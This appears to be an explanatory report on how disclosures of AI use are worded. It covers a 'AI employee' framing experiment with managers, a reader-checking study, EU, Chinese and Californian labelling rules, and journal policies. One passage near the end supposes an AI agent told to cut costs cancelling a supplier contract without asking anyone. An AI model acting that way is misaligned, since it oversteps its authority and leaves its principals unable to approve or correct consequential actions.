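A board member who distrusts the figures in the charity's report may still never open the ledgers, and so miss the duplicated grant. The wording of a disclosure could therefore lower people's trust without making them check more carefully. It could also make them check less carefully even if they report the same level of trust.

### Why doubt doesn't always lead to checking

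Checking takes time, and people weigh that time against what they stand to lose. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and verify the result. The paper cites research in which people verified less when they were short of time, had a lot on their minds or faced a complex task, which is also when AI is most likely to fail.

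A simple rule shows where a role word might come in. A manager who considers only his own costs will check a draft if:

a × p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the draft contains a serious error, d is the chance that checking finds it, L is the loss if it gets through, and c is the effort of checking. The term a is felt accountability, the share of the loss that the manager expects to answer for.

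Suppose 6% of drafts contain a serious error, a ten-minute check finds it 80% of the time, and an error that gets through causes the charity 450 minutes of extra work. The check saves the charity an average of 21.6 minutes, more than the ten it takes. A manager who feels answerable for half the loss counts the saving as 10.8 minutes, so he still checks. If the phrase "our AI employee" lowers that share to 40%, the saving falls to 8.6 minutes, and he signs without checking. If an error caused 1,000 minutes of extra work, he would check under either wording. A role word that shifts accountability would therefore affect only people who were already close to not checking, which makes its effect hard to detect in an average.

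People examine information more thoroughly when they expect someone to evaluate their judgment, according to a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock cited in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The same seems to hold when the information comes from a machine. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself, leads to two kinds of mistake. The board would make an error of omission if it missed the duplicate because the software raised no warning, and an error of commission if it accepted the software's total even though the ledger showed a different one. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer such mistakes when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

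In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) had people do a sorting and assembly task with a person, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot, which was presented as a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor. People kept more responsibility for the task with the machine-like robot than with the human-like one, especially when the machine-like robot was their subordinate. This supports the worry that calling AI an "employee" can weaken people's sense of accountability, since a subordinate machine is close to what most people mean by a tool. But the clearest difference came from the robot's appearance, which a line on a cover page can't change. People who feel responsible may also still overlook a mistake.

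### Scoring a check

To measure checking itself, researchers can plant errors in a document and count how many people find. The count alone is not enough, because someone who marked every line would find them all. Two further measures deal with this:

Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Recall = correct flags ÷ all planted errors

Suppose a budget report contains 10 planted errors, and a reviewer flags 8 items, 5 of which are real errors. Her precision is 5 ÷ 8, or 0.63, and her recall is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.50. The F1 score combines the two:

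F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Her F1 is 0.56. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, as two more extreme reviewers of the same report show.

| Reviewer | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads with ordinary care | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Flags almost everything | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Flags one obvious error and stops | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

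F1 weights missed errors and false alarms equally. For the charity, a missed error would be worse, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check, while an unnoticed duplicate grant hides a deficit. Recall is therefore more useful than F1 for an organisation in that position.

### Three descriptions of the same documents

In January 2026, Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives who worked in human resources or finance, most of them in the United States. About a week later, they invited the same people to review five documents containing planted errors. The human resources managers received job descriptions, and the finance managers received budget documents much like the charity's. They had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Of the 857 who took part, 44 failed an attention check, leaving 813 for the analysis.

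The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three accounts of where the drafts had come from. The documents themselves did not change.

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the draft | "You", using an AI tool | "ALEX-3, your AI employee" | "Alex, your employee" |
| Time in the role | You "recently started using" it | On your team for 6 months | On your team for 6 months, a recent hire |
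| Place in the organisation | None given | Your direct report, on the organisation chart | Your direct report, on the organisation chart |

After the review, managers said how confident they felt about signing off and whether they wanted someone else to check the documents too. They also divided accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and anyone else, in shares that had to total 100%.

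On average, the wording made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The average F1 score was 0.48 with the tool wording, and the employee wording lowered it by 0.003. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a drop of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so the study was large enough to rule out a big average effect. Managers caught only about 41% of the errors when they thought a tool had made the draft, and no wording raised that figure noticeably.

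In the survey, 23% of managers said their organisation listed AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. The result that attracted attention comes from this group, for whom the employee wording seemed to matter a great deal.

| Measure | All managers: tool wording | All managers: change with employee wording | AI agents on the chart: tool wording | AI agents on the chart: change with employee wording |
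|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, out of 100 | 48 | −0.3 | 44 | −6.9 |
| Planted errors caught (recall) | 41% | −0.3 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for further review at a possible cost | 46% | +2.2 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Accountability given to oneself | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Accountability given to the AI | 14% | +3.1 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers treat "AI employee" as empty talk unless their own organisation has made the idea official. Where it has, managers start to see the draft as somebody else's work, and whoever produced it seems responsible for the mistakes. They therefore shift some of the accountability to the AI, which can't bear it. One manager told the researchers that nobody would penalise the AI for a mistake, but also that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

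These managers' self-reports gave little warning of the change. The employee wording did not detectably alter their confidence in signing off. In the earlier survey, 66% of managers at organisations with AI agents on the org chart had said that they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of managers elsewhere. Yet with the tool wording, managers at organisations with AI agents on the chart scored 44 on F1, while the others scored 49.

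### How much weight the result can bear

The subgroup is small. Wiles and colleagues do not give its size, but 23% of 813 is about 187 people, or roughly 62 per wording. Of the 813 managers, 100 never submitted their reviewed documents and so have no F1 score, which leaves about 55 per wording. With groups this small, only large estimates can reach statistical significance, and those that do tend to exaggerate the true effect.

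The charts in the draft show 90% confidence intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than the usual 95% ones and so make the results look more certain. Based on the published standard errors, a rough 95% interval for the 7-point drop in F1 runs from almost zero to about 13 points.

A subgroup finding also needs evidence that the subgroup differs from everyone else. The gap between managers with and without AI agents on the chart has a p-value of about 0.03 for F1 and about 0.004 for requests for further review. For the two accountability measures it is 0.06 and 0.07, just short of the usual threshold. These p-values need correction because the researchers examined many outcomes. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest and strictest kind, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The F1 result would no longer be significant after correcting for even two tests, whereas the result for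 review requests would still be significant after correcting for ten. The evidence that managers passed work on is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they caught fewer errors.

Researchers can guard against chance findings by announcing their analyses in advance. Bedard (2026) registered the experiment in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* three days before it began. The public entry lists error detection, requests for review, confidence and several attitudes as outcomes, but doesn't mention organisation charts or the division of accountability. The detailed analysis plan is not public and may mention both. However, the researchers balanced the three groups on field of work, frequency of reviewing and use of AI, but not on whether AI agents were on the organisation chart, which the survey had also asked about. This suggests that splitting the results by whether AI agents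 were on the chart was not central to the original design. Heil's (2026) blog post on a later version of the paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, also notes that this was not the main preregistered split.

Managers did not choose their wording, so the comparison within the subgroup is still fair. The reason for the larger effect there is less certain, because organisations with AI agents on the chart differ from others in many ways. They are larger, more of them are technology companies, and more of their staff in the survey (43%, compared with 30% elsewhere) were ordinary managers, the lowest rank surveyed, rather than directors or executives. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size would produce the same pattern, and none did. They did not report a similar check for seniority.

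### More than one word changed

Another problem is that the prompts change much more than the role word. The manager is reviewing a draft she made herself in the tool version, but a subordinate's draft in the employee version. She has also only recently started using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 has been on her team for six months, and it is sensible to check a new system more closely than one that has worked for half a year without trouble. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the whole account of how the work was done, including the word "employee".

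The results for Alex, the human employee, help separate these explanations. Alex also had six months on the team, a reporting line and a place on the chart. If those details were enough to make managers less careful, they should have had that effect with Alex's drafts too. But among managers with AI agents on the chart, the estimated F1 score was about 5 points higher for Alex than for the tool, and requests for further review were about 14 points lower. So the details alone probably don't explain the drop for ALEX-3. They might still matter when combined with AI, and describing Alex as a recent hire gave managers a reason to check closely.

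Wiles and colleagues present a second regression as an additional test against this human benchmark. Its estimates for the subgroup (−0.084 for F1 and 0.251 for review requests) and their standard errors are identical to those in the first regression, because it is the same statistical model with a different baseline group. It therefore adds no new evidence.

The experiment partly tests whether accountability drives effort, and the results are mixed. In organisations with AI agents on the chart, managers assigned more accountability to the AI and checked less, as the theory predicts. In organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, the employee wording also moved accountability towards the AI, by about 5.5 points, and away from the manager by a similar amount. But there the F1 score rose by only half a point, and requests for review hardly changed. If feeling less accountable were enough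 to make managers check less, checking should have declined in these organisations too. Both comparisons are exploratory, however, and the forced division may overstate how much less accountable the managers felt. A shift of 5.5 points may also be too small to change many decisions, such as that of the manager in the example, who would check under either wording.

A cleaner experiment would change only the noun used for the AI. All the managers would read that it joined their team's work six months ago and drafted these documents, but some would see it called an "AI employee" and the rest an "AI system". Half the managers in each group could also read that they would have to explain any missed errors to a superior. If the employee wording weakened checking only among managers who didn't expect to explain their errors, that would be good evidence that accountability was the cause.

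### Asking someone else to look

Managers with AI agents on their org chart who read about an AI employee were more likely to ask for another reviewer. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, calls this "passing the buck" in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) and says it creates extra work for colleagues. Emma Wiles similarly says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that managers don't necessarily think the AI's work is good, but feel that it is "already not my job".

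The way the researchers measured these requests allows a more charitable interpretation. When nothing was at stake, almost all managers wanted another review (98% of the comparison group). The researchers then asked again, but this time managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Under these terms, only 45% of the comparison group requested one.

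The second question is therefore a bet on one's own performance. A manager who thinks she has missed most of the errors should ask, and the average manager in the subgroup did miss most of them, catching only 37% even with the tool wording. The published estimates imply that about 51% of the subgroup made the winning choice with the tool wording and about 68% with the employee wording. Some of that increase is automatic, since people who catch fewer errors more often have good reason to ask. Still, the result is hard to explain by buck-passing alone, and managers may have put in less effort with the employee wording and known it.

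Whether the final document gets worse depends on what the second reviewer does. Suppose the documents contain 100 errors, and she finds 40% of the errors left in any document she receives.

| | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the manager catches | 37 | 30 |
| Errors left | 63 | 70 |
| Chance that the manager asks for a second review | 50% | 72% |
| Errors the second reviewer catches, on average | 13 | 20 |
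| Total caught | 50 | 50 |

On these assumptions, the extra reviews almost exactly make up for the weaker checking, and the drawback of the employee wording is that it takes up the second reviewer's time. More errors get through if the second reviewer also assumes that somebody else has checked, or if the organisation has nobody to send the report to, as is probably the case at the charity. The experiment measured only requests for a second review, so it can't show which outcome is more common in real offices.

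Heil quotes a passage from the later version of the paper that gives another motive for requesting a review. A request "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone", which may reduce the manager's share of the blame if an error comes out. That motive would apply to a human employee's work too, yet requests did not rise for Alex. The motive may be stronger with an AI employee because no person below the manager can share the blame.

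### How a subgroup became "managers"

Many people will know the experiment only through summaries, and several of these omit that the finding applies only to managers with AI agents on the chart. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary by the consulting firm that employs three of the four researchers, states that in a study of more than 1,200 managers, those who saw AI presented as an employee identified 18% fewer errors. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither mentions the condition. In a short summary for BCG's research institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also omit it when they report that humanising AI can "reduce review quality". Rogelberg's article describes a general effect too, under a headline claiming that AI employees are making human workers "sloppier and lazier".

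The March draft reports a 16% decline, which is the 7-point drop in F1 divided by the starting score of 44. A reader who applied the 18% figure to everyone would be badly misled. In the full sample, the share of errors caught fell by 0.3 points from 41%, a relative drop of less than 1%, and the confidence interval excludes a drop as large as 18%. The phrase "more than 1,200 managers" is also misleading, because that many answered the survey, but the subgroup comparison of F1 scores between the tool and employee wordings rests on roughly 110 people.

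Other accounts were more careful. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, explains that the stated source generally made little difference and that the effect appeared at companies with AI agents on their org charts. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written for an MIT research initiative, also reports both results, but adds that managers were most careful when they thought a human had done the work. That was true of managers at those companies, but across all managers, the scores for drafts attributed to a human and to a tool differed by only a tenth of a point. HCAMag's article also mentions the org-chart condition, but only after opening with the claim that managers check less carefully as soon as they think of an AI as a coworker.

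The March draft is marked preliminary, and the paper has since been revised. HCAMag cites a July 2026 version subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", and Heil, writing in November, cites one called "Evidence on Delegation and Accountability". The revisions don't seem to have changed the main results. Heil reports that the average effect was small and non-significant, and that the subgroup detected 17% fewer errors, with the same changes in review requests and accountability as before.

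The charity doesn't list AI agents on an organisation chart, so the best estimate from this experiment is that writing "by our AI employee" on one cover page would hardly change how closely a manager there checked the report. The warning is more relevant to a company that has already given its software a name, a job description and a line manager.

### Readers who could pay to see a source

Managers review documents as part of their job, but most people who see a disclosure are readers with no duty to check anything. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) measured whether such readers would check anyway. They recruited 40 people around a research institute and had each of them read 12 short news articles in three sessions of four. ChatGPT had either lightly edited each article or written most of it from a source.

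In the first session, nobody saw a disclosure. In the other two sessions, one group saw a single line above each article, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the result, and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, readers could use a token to reveal its source. The researchers falsely told them that tokens were limited, so that each check would seem to leave fewer for later.

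| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Readers checked more when they saw either disclosure, but trusted the articles less only when the disclosure was detailed. If that is right, a short notice could prompt people to look at the evidence without making them think worse of the article.

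The effects differed between lifestyle and political articles. The drop in trust was significant only for lifestyle articles. For political articles, trust was almost the same under all three conditions, even though readers checked significantly more often with the detailed disclosure than with none. The one-line disclosure had its clearest effect on lifestyle articles that AI had mostly written, where readers spent 0.50 tokens per article, compared with 0.18 without a disclosure. It made no difference to checking for lightly edited lifestyle articles.

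The order of the sessions is a bigger problem because everyone read the articles without disclosures first. Some of the later rise in checking may have come from practice with the tokens or a wish to use them up. Eight people said they used a token because they had reached the last article. This could have happened in any session, but someone who has finished two sessions without running out of tokens has more reason to use them freely in the third. To rule this out, half the participants would have needed to see the disclosures first.

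The two disclosures can be compared without that problem, because both appeared in the second and third sessions. This comparison also comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. But only 16 people saw the single line and 18 saw the paragraph, and the difference in checking between the groups was small. The paragraph also contained more information, so even a reliable difference could not be attributed to phrasing alone. Its statement that a human had reviewed the article might have persuaded readers that they didn't need to check. There was no sign of this, though a study of this size could easily have missed it.

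Interviews after the sessions suggest that distrust was not the only reason people checked. When asked why they had spent tokens, 22 participants mentioned interest in the topic and 19 mentioned trust. Prajod and colleagues had originally treated token spending as a measure of low trust, but concluded from these answers that curiosity was the main motive.

Prajod and colleagues told participants to read the notice before each article, but six of the 40 said they had not noticed or read it in at least one session, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Six people also expected readers to skip the longer version, and some compared it to the cookie notices that people accept without reading. In everyday use, a paragraph-long disclosure that prompts careful readers to check may therefore reach fewer of them than a single line would.

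The check was also limited. A token revealed the original news organisation's logo and its article's headline, which shows that a source exists but not that the new article reports it accurately. Heil makes a similar point about office workers who open the document an AI has cited and confirm that it matches the AI's answer. The document may be out of date or wrong, and there may be nobody responsible for keeping it correct. In the charity's case, a board member could confirm that the report's figures came from the analyst's spreadsheets and still approve a budget that counts the same $200,000 twice.

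## How laws, journals, newsrooms and companies word disclosures

Many people who disclose AI use have to follow a law, a journal's template or an employer's policy. Nearly all of these rules require people to say that AI was involved. The rules differ on whether people must also say how much of the work the AI did, who checked it and who is responsible for it.

### Labels in law

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. An organisation that uses AI to write or alter text informing the public on matters of public interest must "disclose that the text has been artificially generated or manipulated". Similar wording covers deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that people could mistake for real. People can learn from the required wording that AI was involved and get a slight hint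 of how much it did, but not whether anyone checked the content or who is responsible for it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) specifies a label for meeting this duty. Organisations that sign the voluntary code must use the letters "AI" as the label's main visual element. The Commission supplies three free icons, one with only the letters, one that adds "GENERATED" for fully AI-made content, and one that adds "MODIFIED" for content that AI partly changed.

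The code encourages signatories to add a word such as "modified" to the icon but doesn't require it, even though icons with a word did significantly better on noticeability and clarity in the user tests it reports from several member states. People noticed all the designs easily. The code gives no sample sizes or scores, so readers can't judge how large the advantage was.

Neither "generated" nor "modified" is a good description of a draft that a model writes and a person then edits, like the charity's report. The law firm Philip Lee explains that the "generated" icon is for work with no human-created elements or human editorial control apart from prompting, while the "modified" icon is for existing human work that AI has partly changed. The charity would probably have to use the plain "AI" icon, which doesn't show how much of the work the AI did.

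According to the code, the label should indicate AI's role, not whether the content is trustworthy, but readers don't reliably distinguish the two. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people seemed to treat an AI label as a sign that a claim was false.

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 1, 2025. The national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, requires a written label on a text to contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and either "generation" or "synthesis". The required words are the same whether a service writes text or edits it, so readers can learn from the label that AI was used but not how much of the work it did.

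Under China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), labels show how certain the platform is that content is AI-generated, which the European icons do not. Online platforms must check each file for a hidden marker. If they find one, they label the content as AI-generated. If they find no marker but the user declares AI use, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If they only detect traces of AI, they label it as suspected AI-generated content.

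In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, an official at China's internet regulator describes the labeling system as a way to establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. However, the hidden data identifies the company that provided the AI service and the platform that distributed the content, neither of which necessarily decided to publish it.

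California's rules, which also took effect on August 2, 2026, apply to AI services with more than one million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires these services to offer users a visible label that "identifies content as AI-generated content", which users can decline. The services must also include a hidden label with the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The section covers images, video and audio, so it would not apply to a written budget report.

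Laws in China and California put the most specific disclosures where ordinary readers won't see them. These disclosures may help an investigator trace a fake video to the system that made it, but they don't help a viewer decide whom to ask about an error.

### When human review removes the label

Under the EU rules, a publisher can leave AI-written text unlabelled if someone has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it. A person or organisation must also hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) require the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval doesn't count, and the exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the reviewer has signed off.

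The charity's report to its board falls outside the rule because it is an internal document. If the charity published the report on its website, the rule would probably apply, since the guidelines list investor reports on a listed company's website as an example. The analyst read every page but never checked the totals, so the review would probably fail the test and the charity would have to label the report. If the analyst had checked the figures properly, the charity could have published the report without mentioning AI.

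The exemption gives publishers who fear losing readers' trust a reason to pay for a proper review, but also a reason to exaggerate the quality of a poor one. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the code does not require publishers to document each review, which could make it hard to prove that a publisher's claim is false.

The exemption also changes what readers can infer from a label or its absence, though few are likely to know this. A label on this kind of text suggests that nobody reviewed it adequately, unless the publisher labeled it voluntarily. A missing label could mean that a person wrote the text or that AI wrote it and a person checked it.

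They may not easily find out who is responsible either. Under the guidelines, the responsible party's name and contact details should be easy to find, and a website's terms and conditions are one suggested place for them. But the same guidelines rule out terms of use as a place for the AI label itself, because users often don't read them.

The code and the guidelines also differ on which texts need a label. The Act exempts a text only if someone has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so a company must label an unreviewed article on its website even though it is responsible for the article. The code describes the texts that need a label as those that nobody has reviewed and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Taken literally, this would exempt the company's article. According to the guidelines, the code does not replace the Act.

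### Statements in research papers

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says in *Use of AI by Authors* that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy ...". Authors who use AI must describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics also bars AI authors, and *AI Disclosure with DAISY* found the same ban at all 11 major publishers it reviewed, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley.

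Journals and conferences agree less about what to disclose. Publishers typically require authors to disclose AI-generated text, code or figures, but not AI help with grammar or style. *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, requires authors to disclose AI help with hypotheses, proofs or the interpretation of results, but only recommends disclosing that AI drafted parts of the paper. So if an ICLR paper doesn't mention AI drafting, readers can be less sure that there was none than they could be with a typical journal paper.

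Some journals supply a ready-made statement. SBMU Journals' *AI and Authorship* provides one with blanks for the tool's name and the reason for using it, followed by a pre-written sentence saying that the authors reviewed and edited the result. An author who checked every reference would print the same sentence as one who skimmed the text, so readers can't tell from it how careful the check was.

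ICLR's sample statement is more informative. Authors list the tasks they used AI for and those they didn't. They declare "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work", describe the checks they made and take responsibility for the final content. One example of a check is that two authors tested the AI-written code. Authors could still copy most of this statement without thinking, as with the identical disclosures that Mohapatra and Pruthi found at the 2026 conference. The description of the checks is the hardest part to copy convincingly, because it should differ from paper to paper.

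These rules have had limited effect so far. In a sample of 100 recent papers from selective journals and conferences, the DAISY researchers found only two disclosure statements, and in one of those the authors reported using no AI.

### Forms that write the statement

DAISY is a form designed to make disclosure easier. Authors rate the AI's contribution to each of six activities, such as brainstorming, data analysis and proofreading, as none, low, medium or high, and can add notes on what the AI did. The designers' initial list of requirements did not include checking the AI's output, but the finished form has an open field for human review steps.

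In the main study, 31 academics each wrote disclosures for one of their own papers with and without the form. With the form, their statements were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. This is partly because people filling in a form about six activities will naturally mention more of them. More surprisingly, the extra detail did not make the academics less comfortable with their disclosures. The study did not test how readers reacted, and the researchers had no record of the academics' actual AI use to compare with the statements.

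IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* describes a similar toolkit based on three questions: how much work the human did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the final work. The toolkit then generates a long or short statement, much as Creative Commons provides standard copyright licences.

IBM's researchers had first surveyed 155 IBM workers about how much credit people and AI deserved in different situations. The workers' answers depended on both the amount and the type of contribution, which supports asking about each separately. But the survey didn't test whether readers understand the statements. A code such as "AIA No AI 1.0", which IBM's article uses, would mean little to a board member without the sentence beside it.

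The visible labels and the longer statements convey very different amounts of information.

| Label or statement | AI's share | What the AI was | Who checked | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU icon | Roughly, if the optional word appears | "AI" | – | – |
| Chinese label on text | – | "AI" or "artificial intelligence" | – | – |
| Californian visible label | – | "AI" | – | – |
| SBMU Journals' template | The purpose only | The tool's name | The authors, in a ready-made sentence | The authors, under the journal's policy |
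| ICLR's sample statement | A list of tasks | "Generative AI tools" | The authors, with details | The authors |
| DAISY | Four levels for each activity | The tool's name | An open field | The authors |
| IBM's toolkit | Relative to the human's | "AI" | The reviewer | The person who approved the work, by implication |

### Asking authors to show that they understand

All of these statements depend on authors' honesty. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. So many submissions to the 2026 track appeared to break the conference's rules on AI that NeurIPS (2026) concluded that "relying on author declarations is insufficient". It began to audit papers that showed significant AI involvement by looking into how the authors had produced them.

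STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work, as a test of understanding. Authors may still use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) instead proposes sorting papers in the field into tracks by how much AI contributed. This would make the AI's share more visible but wouldn't show whether the authors understood the result.

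The video is evidence that at least one person can explain the result and might be able to answer for it, but it doesn't show how much of the work AI did. It isn't proof, because an author could read out a script that AI wrote, and nobody can question a recording. A live version might work well at the charity. If the board had asked the analyst to go through the income table grant by grant, there's a good chance one of them would have noticed that the same $200,000 was listed twice.

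### Platforms and newsrooms

In 2024, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that it appeared on photographs with only minor AI edits. The old wording misleadingly implied that AI had made the whole picture. The new wording avoids this but is vaguer, and readers learn only that AI may have played some part unless they open the label.

EU law exempts minor edits from labelling. According to the European Commission's guidelines, changes such as colour correction or removing a passer-by from the background usually don't turn a photograph into a deepfake, though larger changes to a news photograph might. When a picture needs a label, a reader who doesn't click learns more from the "MODIFIED" icon than from "AI info".

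Newsrooms often emphasise checking more than labels. In 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists to treat any generative AI output as "unvetted source material". This rule could prevent errors without readers knowing about it. EU law similarly lets news organisations rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exemption. A newsroom that wants credit for its checks still has to tell readers about them, as most of the disclosures in the Trusting News test did.

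### "AI employees" and the people responsible for them

A company that calls its software an "AI employee" implies that the software has duties and, wrongly, that it can answer for its work. A survey by Wiles and colleagues found that some organisations go further and put AI agents on their organisation charts.

One proposal pairs each agent with a named person responsible for its work. The entry "ALEX-3, AI employee" might become "ALEX-3, an AI system that drafts budgets. Priya Shah approves its drafts and answers for them." For published text, the EU code similarly requires signatories that use the exemption and have no established editorial procedures to record the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility.

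Skitka and colleagues' experiment on accountability and automated aids gives this idea some support. But people may feel much less accountable when their name is on a chart than when an experimenter is about to review their answers. The named person also needs enough time and authority to check the work. Without both, the company has only chosen in advance whom to blame, much as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

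### Human-like terms in statutes

The Brookings commentary argues that lawmakers should avoid human-like descriptions of AI altogether. It recommends using verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for what systems do, and reserving "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal or practical effects. Instead of saying "AI verifies identity", a law could specify that a contractor uses a face-matching algorithm from a particular developer, trained on specified data and with defined thresholds.

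One of the commentary's four reasons is that human-like language shifts attention from the people who built and deployed a system to the system itself. The evidence that such language also shifts blame is weak, and the large test by Hou and colleagues found almost no effect. Lawyers and regulators might react differently, but that study doesn't show that they would.

Human-like verbs also make poor specifications. A contract for a system that can "see an apple" doesn't establish how often it may be wrong or in what light it has to work, so an official could not test whether the system met the requirement. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how readers assign blame or what officials think about machine minds. The commentary also argues that human-like terms help companies market ordinary data processing as autonomous intelligence, and that they may conflict with the established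 AI governance principles of transparency and accountability.

Mechanical language can mislead too. If a company tells an AI agent to reduce its costs, and the agent cancels a supplier's contract without asking anyone, a disclosure that the company "used a tool to rank suppliers" would lead readers to assume that a person saw the ranking and chose to cancel. A law that covered only systems that score or rank might also miss one that acts on its own output. The word "agent" can be useful here, and Brookings acknowledges that it has a technical meaning in AI research, where it means a system that selects actions to optimise some measure of performance.

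A law can avoid both problems by describing the action and naming the organisation behind it. "The company ran an AI system that cancelled the contract without human approval" makes clear that nobody approved the step, without suggesting that the software had motives, and keeps the company as the subject of the main verb. The experiments by Carro and Lagnado suggest that such details can affect whom people blame.

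### A better disclosure for the budget report

The charity could apply the same principle to its cover page:

> A language model drafted all the text and tables in this report from our grant spreadsheets. Dana Reed, a budget analyst, read the draft and changed a few sentences but did not check the totals against the ledgers. Reed is responsible for the report and will answer questions about it.

This wording covers the task, how much the AI did, what was checked and who is responsible. It doesn't use a role word such as "assistant" or "coauthor", so the board doesn't have to work out what that word implies about who did what. It also identifies what nobody checked, which is where the error was.

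Few analysts would want to tell a board that they "did not check the totals". Some would check the ledgers first, find the duplicated grant and then report what they had checked. Others would leave the admission out or claim a check they hadn't made. The charity could reduce that temptation by requiring every report to include separate entries for what had and hadn't been checked. A standard line such as "reviewed by our staff" would be easier to fill in but would tell the board much less.

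Only some of this has experimental support.

| Part of the disclosure | What experiments support | What rests on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Task and extent | Readers' belief in a text can depend on how much of it they think AI wrote | Stating the extent helps readers find errors |
| Human check | Trust rose as news labels became more detailed, but the test did not isolate the statement about review | Naming what nobody checked leads readers to check it |
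| Responsible person | Accountability can reduce mistakes with automated aids | A name on the cover makes that person more careful and helps readers assign blame fairly |
| No "AI employee" | Managers with AI agents on their organisation charts may catch fewer errors with that wording | Leaving the phrase out helps in organisations without such charts |

In the study by Prajod and colleagues, detailed disclosures led readers to trust lifestyle articles less, and some participants expected people to skip the disclosures. The charity could print a short version on the cover, such as "Drafted by AI, totals not checked against the ledgers", and put the full statement at the top of the first page. If there is room for only one fact besides the AI's involvement, the missing check is probably the most useful, because the board can have the totals checked before approving the budget.
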